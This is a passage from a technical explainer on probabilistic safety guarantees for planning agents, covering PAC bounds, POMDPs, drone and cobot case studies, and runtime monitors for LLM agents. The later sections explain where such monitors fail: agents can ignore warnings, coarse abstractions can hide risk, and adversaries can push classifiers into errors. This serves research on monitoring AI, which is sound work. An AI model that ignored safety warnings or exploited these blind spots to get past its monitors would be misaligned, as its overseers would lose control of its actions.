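For some requirements, no fixed number of samples is enough, whatever the algorithm. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula can be learned with a PAC guarantee in every MDP only if some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a run satisfies it. This condition holds for "no crash in the first 100 steps" but not for "never crash".

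Their example has three states: a start, a goal and a trap. At the start, one action leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to the trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which.

1. An agent that always takes the right action reaches the goal with probability one, and an agent that always takes the wrong one ends up in the trap with probability one.
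2. The agent can tell the actions apart only after it has seen a transition out of the start. The probability of seeing none in N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ.
3. Without that evidence, the agent can only guess, so in at least one of the two possible worlds it fails at least half the time.
4. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, it needs N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, this is 230 samples for p = 0.01 and about 23,000 for p = 0.0001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is always enough. A step limit removes the problem, because a rare transition then hardly matters. With p = 0.0001, even the wrong action has a probability of less than 0.01 of leading to the trap within 100 steps.

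*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements in general. Checking a given strategy can be just as hard. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026), Akshay, Bansal and Mahla consider proofs that a strategy reaches its target with probability one. Such a proof assigns each state a number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step until the target is reached. Without further information, no algorithm can produce or check these numbers with a PAC guarantee from a bounded number of samples.

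Researchers have found several ways to get a guarantee back:

- **Assume a minimum probability.** With a known p_min, Akshay and colleagues can learn a correct proof. They estimate the model and use the expected number of steps to the target as the number for each state.
- **Assume a time limit on settling down.** Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, assume that the designer knows how long a run takes to show its permanent behaviour. More precisely, this is the time by which a run has, with high probability, visited every state in some inescapable set twice. The number of samples is then polynomial in this time and the other parameters.
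- **Accept a guarantee only in the limit.** Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, guess p_min = 1/2ᵏ in round k, and halve ε and δ each round as well. With probability one, every strategy after some round is optimal, but the user cannot tell when that round has come.
- **Change the objective.** Some algorithms learn a substitute that matches the LTL formula only at extreme settings. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that no actual run can use those settings.

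These assumptions can be of little help in practice. Perez and colleagues show how to calculate a settling time from p_min, but their formula gives about 600 billion steps for ten states, p_min = 0.1 and an error of 0.1.

### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives only an observation, which may be the same in several states. A strategy must therefore choose each action based on the history of observations and actions.

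Suppose that the weather is good or bad with probability 1/2 each and stays the same for the whole delivery. In good weather, the short route always gets the robot there on time. In bad weather, it causes a crash with probability 0.4 and otherwise gets the robot there on time. The long route is unaffected. A robot that knows nothing about the weather faces the original problem, because the average crash probability is still 0.2. A sensor that is right 80% of the time helps a great deal:

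| What the robot knows | Best on-time probability with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the weather | 0.6 |
| One sensor reading | 0.713 |
| The majority of three independent readings | 0.733 |
| The weather itself | 0.75 |

After one "good" reading, the probability of bad weather is 0.2, so the short route has a risk of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The agent's belief is its probability distribution over the hidden states. A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, but that MDP can be infinite. If the robot has seen d more "bad" readings than "good" ones, the odds of bad weather are 4ᵈ to 1, and d can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

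### Why the threshold problem becomes undecidable

Suilen and colleagues note that computing optimal strategies for POMDPs is undecidable when there is no step limit. This is true even when the agent observes nothing, so that a deterministic strategy is just a list of actions. Deciding whether some finite list leads to a goal with a probability above a given bound is the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, which is known to be undecidable.

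In the proof, the list of actions encodes a step-by-step record of a computer program's run. The hidden state changes at random, which in effect checks random parts of the record, so a false step lowers the probability of success. The agent cannot see which parts are being checked, so it cannot falsify only the others. A list that meets the probability threshold exists exactly when the program halts, so deciding whether there is one would solve the halting problem.

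If the goal is to finish a delivery without a crash, a program can still search through longer and longer plans. It will eventually find one whose probability of success is above the bound if such a plan exists, but otherwise the search may never end. With a fixed step limit, there are only finitely many plans to compare, so the problem is decidable.

### Controllers with limited memory

The usual compromise is to fix the number of memory states in advance. The resulting finite-memory controller chooses an action based on its current memory state and the latest observation, then updates its memory. For example, the robot could use a few memory states to count three sensor readings.

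Once the controller is fixed, the POMDP becomes a finite Markov chain, and a model checker can calculate its risk as usual. Finding the controller is harder than solving an MDP because the controller must make the same choice in all hidden states that look alike. Solving the Bellman equation gives the best action for each state separately, so the resulting strategy could require the robot to take the short route only in good weather, which the robot cannot do.

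For randomised controllers, the unknown choice probabilities become variables, and the risk is a ratio of polynomials in them. Nested thresholds lead to similar arithmetic. Solvers often find only a locally best answer, but any controller they find can still be fully guaranteed to meet the threshold in the model. If they find none, a controller with more memory might still meet the threshold.

### Shields over sets of possible states

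When no risk is acceptable, a shield only has to track which states the agent might be in, not how likely each one is. It updates this set after each action and observation, and it allows an action only if every state the action could lead to is safe and the agent can continue safely from the new set. A model with 20 states has 1,048,575 non-empty sets of states, so the calculation is finite but can be large.

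These sets leave out probabilities, which matter when the threshold is positive. The robot's sensor can be wrong, so both kinds of weather remain possible after any reading, and a shield of this kind would always block the short route. Yet after a "good" reading, the short route has a risk of only 0.08. To allow the short route in that case, a shield would have to track probabilities as well, which brings back the infinite set of beliefs.

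The problem becomes easier when the hidden part never changes, as with the weather. This case can be modelled as a multi-environment MDP, in which the agent is in one of several known MDPs but does not know which. Suilen and colleagues compare how hard it is to decide whether an agent can reach a target with probability one. This is EXPTIME-complete for general POMDPs but PSPACE-complete for multi-environment MDPs, where a polynomial amount of computer memory is enough. The gap is wider for requirements about what happens forever, such as those in LTL. Deciding whether an agent can meet them with probability one is undecidable for POMDPs but still PSPACE-complete for multi-environment MDPs.

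## Where has this been used to constrain planning agents?

### Searching with unmanned aircraft

An unmanned aircraft that searches an area for lost objects has to choose a path and decide when to recharge. Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues modelled such missions as MDPs in *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, using figures from simulations of a quadrotor in a laboratory at the University of Glasgow. They aimed to minimise the expected mission time.

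The models include a strict safety rule but set no threshold between 0 and 1. The aircraft may not fly to a cell if it would then have too little battery to return to base. The models leave out such moves, as a shield for λ = 0 would. This rule and a simplified return flight reduced one model from 24.3 to 11.8 million states.

The objects' locations are unknown, so the natural model is a POMDP, but PRISM's prototype for POMDPs could not handle the problem. An ordinary MDP was enough because the belief has a simple form. If one object is equally likely to be in any of n unexplored cells, the next cell the aircraft explores contains it with probability 1/n, so the state only has to record which cells have been explored.

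That record is still large, because each extra cell can double it. These are some of the results for one hidden object:

| Aircraft | Grid | States | Lowest expected mission time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 × 4 | 403,298 | 24.0 | 1.2 seconds |
| One | 6 × 4 | 64,541,199 | 34.3 | 3.3 minutes |
| Two | 4 × 4 | 15,555,103 | 17.5 | 53 seconds |
| Two, either of which may wait at base | 5 × 4 | 691,136,157 | 20.4 | 4.1 hours |

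In a simpler version with known object positions, the aircraft followed a fixed path and chose only when to recharge. The best strategy recharged when the aircraft was near its base instead of waiting for the battery to run low. Across six layouts, this cut the expected mission time by 39% to 60%. Missions also became more reliable, although that was not the objective. In one layout, the probability of failure fell from 0.051 to 0.025, so a limit of 0.03 would have ruled out waiting for a low battery but allowed the new strategy.

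All these results come from calculations on the models. Giaquinta and colleagues had not yet put the strategies into the aircraft's software, and they list limits on failure and power consumption as future work.

### Robots that share a workspace with people

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) looked for a controller for a robot arm and a spot welder at a UK company. A human operator works next to the machines and exchanges parts with the robot at a workbench. A light barrier and a range finder trigger an emergency stop when someone comes too close. Frequent stops slow production, so they wanted a controller that could choose milder responses and resume work afterwards.

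An engineer first lists the hazards, such as the operator standing close to the welder while it is on. For each hazard, the engineer describes how the sensors detect it, which responses are available, when work may resume and how likely an accident is. A tool called Yap translates this risk model into PRISM commands. In the resulting MDP, each hazard can be inactive, active, mitigated or the cause of an accident.

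In one version, the range finder misses a person with probability 0.05, and an undetected hazard leads to an accident with probability 0.2. Even a controller that always reacts in time would therefore leave an accident risk of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 each time the operator approaches the welder. These probabilities were best guesses, because Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from the factory.

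The largest model had 21,965 states, and PRISM took less than a minute to find a strategy. The requirements included a lower bound on the probability of avoiding accidents. PRISM could not combine all the constraints and objectives in one query, so part of the checking took place afterwards, on the Markov chain of the finished strategy.

The MDP let PRISM choose the operator's actions as well as the controller's, so PRISM optimised both together. When the objective was productivity, the average probability of getting from a hazardous state to a safe one without an accident was 0.72. It rose to 1 when only the controller's actions earned rewards. But a real operator does not follow PRISM's strategy, so even the probability of 1 depends on how people behave.

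A follow-up paper, *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021), modelled the operator's decisions as chance events. For three hazards, the controller raised the average probability of avoiding an accident from 87% to 97%. From the most dangerous state, however, the probability was 63% with or without the controller. The controller would therefore have failed a requirement to keep the risk below 10% in every state.

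A separate comparison shows what milder responses cost. The risk figures are expected totals of penalty points, not probabilities:

| When operator and robot both use the workbench | When the operator enters the cell | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit the robot's force | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Limit the robot's force | Adapt speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
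| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

Limiting the robot's force at the workbench raises productivity by 7.69 units and risk by 9 points. The next step raises productivity by 6.67 units and risk by another 59 points, so a designer with a strict risk limit would probably stop at the second row.

Gleirscher and colleagues translated a strategy into C# code and ran it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell that exchanges data with its controllers as the real equipment does. In 100 randomised tests, the controller detected and handled every hazard, and its slowest reaction took about 40 milliseconds. These results alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

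They then added a second operator. While one operator reached across the workbench, the other walked up to the welder. The controller handled the hazard at the workbench but did not warn the second operator, and the welder stayed on. The model assumed only one operator, who had to leave the workbench before entering the cell. They did not test the controller in the physical cell, partly because of Covid-19 restrictions.

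The search tool in this study, evoChecker, also relaxes the constraints if it finds no solution that meets them. An engineer who overlooked this could install a controller that violates the threshold.

Cano Córdoba built a probabilistic shield for automated valet parking and tested it in a driving simulator.

### Service robots and partial models

Researchers have tested this kind of planning on mobile service robots. Bruno Lacerda, David Parker, Nick Hawes and their colleagues developed a planner whose MDP is a map of places and the connections between them. They used the robot's earlier trips to estimate how long each connection takes and how often it fails. A task is an LTL formula that a finite run can satisfy, such as visiting three rooms while avoiding a fourth.

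In order of priority, the planner maximises the probability of completing the task, maximises the expected progress if the task becomes impossible, and minimises the time. It has no threshold λ, so it makes the risk of failure as small as possible but sets no upper limit on it.

These robots can use small maps, but many planning problems have too many states to build in full. Researchers in automated planning therefore use heuristic search, which explores only the states that a good strategy might visit. In 2016, Felipe Trevizan and colleagues published i-dual, a heuristic search algorithm for constrained stochastic shortest-path problems, in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost while keeping other expected costs within bounds.

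The algorithm applies the linear program over expected action counts to a growing part of the model:

1. Start with the initial state and treat its unexplored successors as temporary goals. Give each one an optimistic estimate of the costs still to come.
2. Solve the linear program for this partial model.
3. Explore the temporary goals that the solution reaches, then solve the program again.
4. Stop when the solution reaches only real goals.

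Suppose the delivery robot's junction has a third route, through a market with a million states. A quick calculation shows that this route has a crash probability of at least 0.3 and an on-time probability of at most 0.7. Compared with the long route, the market adds at most one percentage point of on-time probability for each point of crash risk, while the short route adds two. With λ = 0.1, the linear program therefore sends no flow to the market. The search stops with an on-time probability of 0.6, without exploring the market's million states.

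The resulting strategy is still optimal for the full model. It satisfies the constraint because it uses only explored states. No unexplored route can be better, because even the optimistic estimates for those routes were no better than this strategy. If the estimates are poor, the search may have to explore almost every state.

PLTL-dual, which Peter Baumgartner, Sylvie Thiébaux and Trevizan published in 2018, extends this approach to probability bounds on LTL formulas. It works out what remains to be satisfied in each formula as the search proceeds, so it doesn't need to build a complete automaton first.

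### Agents built on language models

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the strategy in an MDP, for tasks written in PRISM's modelling language. It requires the language model to give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, so the strategy is deterministic and memoryless. The guarantee is as strong as for any other strategy, because the MDP is known. The open models in the experiments performed worse than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

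Researchers learn a model from traces, records of what the agent did and observed, because nobody has a complete MDP for an agent that browses the web or runs a household. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) adds a layer that converts an agent's raw inputs and outputs into transitions of a formal model. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), AgentGuard learns an MDP while the agent runs, and checks probabilities on that MDP.

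Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the most detailed results. Their system, which first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025), learns a Markov chain before deployment and then monitors the agent. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on:

1. An engineer chooses yes-or-no questions that matter for safety: is the stove on, is the agent in the kitchen, and has the time limit passed? The answers form an abstract state, so there are at most eight.
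2. The program converts each trace into a sequence of abstract states and counts the transitions. In the example chain, the probability of turning on the stove from the initial state is 31/184, or about 0.17.
3. It adds one imaginary observation to every transition the engineer considers possible. If a state has four possible successors and 180 observations, a successor that never occurred gets probability 1/184 instead of 0.
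4. During operation, PRISM calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If this risk exceeds λ, the monitor intervenes.

The monitor can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Wang and Wei tested both on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They state thresholds as minimum probabilities of staying safe, which the table converts to maximum risks:

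| λ | Response | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.7 | Halt | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | Halt | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.3 | Halt | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | Halt | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| 0.1 | Warn | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but more than 10% of outcomes were still unsafe. The agent can ignore a warning, and the chain describes how the agent behaved without warnings.

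Halting would guarantee that the threshold is met if the chain were exact and halting were always safe. A task with an initial risk above λ would never begin, and any other task would start with an acceptable risk that halting could only reduce. But halting isn't always safe. For example, an agent that stops in the garden while the stove is on leaves the danger in place.

They also tested the monitor on Apollo, an automated driving system that does not use a language model. The monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios, but false alarms made the stricter thresholds impractical. With λ = 0.7, it warned only when the predicted risk exceeded 70%. There were no false alarms in the safe test runs at this setting, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations, three of them less than a second before. The false-alarm rate was 75% with λ = 0.5 and 100%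 with λ = 0.3.

### Which guarantees survive the abstraction?

Wang and Wei give formulas for the number of traces needed to estimate a risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 traces, and driving scenarios need between 185 and 1,016 under a weaker guarantee. The experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario, so they show that the monitor can be useful but do not guarantee the accuracy of its predictions. Even with enough traces, an error of 0.1 is as large as the strictest threshold in the experiments, and a predicted risk of 0.1 could mean a true risk of 0.2.

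More data cannot correct an abstraction that omits relevant information. Suppose a monitor learns how the delivery robot behaves when it takes the short route after light A and the long route after light B. The learned chain represents the junction as a single state, whichever light came before. Half of the visits to the junction continue along the short route, so the chain predicts a crash probability of 0.1 there. The true probability is 0.2 after light A and 0 after light B. With λ = 0.1, the monitor never intervenes, however much data it has.

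This happens because the chain assumes that the future depends only on the current abstract state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds a test of that assumption. Its program, TraceToChain, converts each step of a trace into a list of numbers, groups similar steps into states and fits a Markov chain. It then checks whether also using the previous state would improve the predictions enough to justify a more complex model.

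With enough data, the test would detect the problem at the robot's junction, because the light comes immediately before it. If the light came several steps earlier, comparing only the last two states could miss the problem. On seven controlled sets of traces, the fitted chains' predictions of the probability of success within a given number of steps were off by at most 0.053. Tests on raw traces from realistic coding and customer-service benchmarks remain future work.

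Choosing the abstract states by hand is slow, so *ATLAS* (2026) has a language model group similar actions and observations into categories, then learns a probabilistic automaton from the results. But a category that combines a harmless action with a dangerous one would hide the risk.

### Checking one tool call at a time

A monitor can check only the action an agent is about to take, so that it doesn't have to predict the agent's future behaviour. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that intercepts each call an agent makes to a tool, such as an email program. It calculates an upper bound on the probability that the call would violate a security policy, given what has happened so far. If the bound is above the threshold, the monitor blocks the call and sends the agent the reason.

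In one of their examples, an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates that the first message contains confidential information with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.25. A rule that blocks only messages with a risk above 0.5 would let both through. The probability that at least one is confidential depends on how the two are related:

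| Relationship between the messages | Probability that at least one is confidential |
|---|---|
| The second is confidential only if the first is | 0.45 |
| Independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875 |
| Never both confidential | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

If the relationship is unknown, a safe monitor has to use 0.70, so it blocks the call at a threshold of 0.5. Calculating the worst case exactly requires a linear program with a variable for every combination of uncertain facts, or about a million variables for 20 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller optimisation problem whose answer is never below the true worst case. The monitor may block a safe call, but it won't underestimate the risk if its inputs are correct.

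Those inputs are the error rates of classifiers and other tools, which engineers estimate from test data. The guarantee also holds only if an attacker cannot make the tools fail more often. This is a strong assumption for a security system, since attackers look for inputs that fool a classifier.

### Quantitative bounds for advanced AI

Some researchers want developers to provide a quantitative safety guarantee before they deploy advanced AI. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

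- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

In the robot example, these are the MDP, the formula P≤0.1 [F crash], and a model checker that issues certificates. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop tools for the approach.

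The main objection is that verifying a strategy is easier than writing the model and safety requirement to check it against. Nobody knows how to write a reliable model of everything a general-purpose AI might affect, or a formula that covers every serious harm. The factory study's model covered one room with known equipment and still left out a second person. Scale is a further problem for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

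Supporters reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete or exact, as long as its errors are on the side of caution. A cautious model can represent uncertainty with a range of probabilities, as a robust MDP does. AI systems could help write models and specifications for people to review, and an AI with a narrow task would need only a narrow specification.

However, caution can remove most of the benefit. If the delivery robot's designer knew nothing about the short route, a cautious model would have to allow for a crash probability of 1 there. Always taking the long route would then give the best guaranteed result. If the designer knew nothing about the long route either, they could not show that any strategy that left the depot met the threshold.
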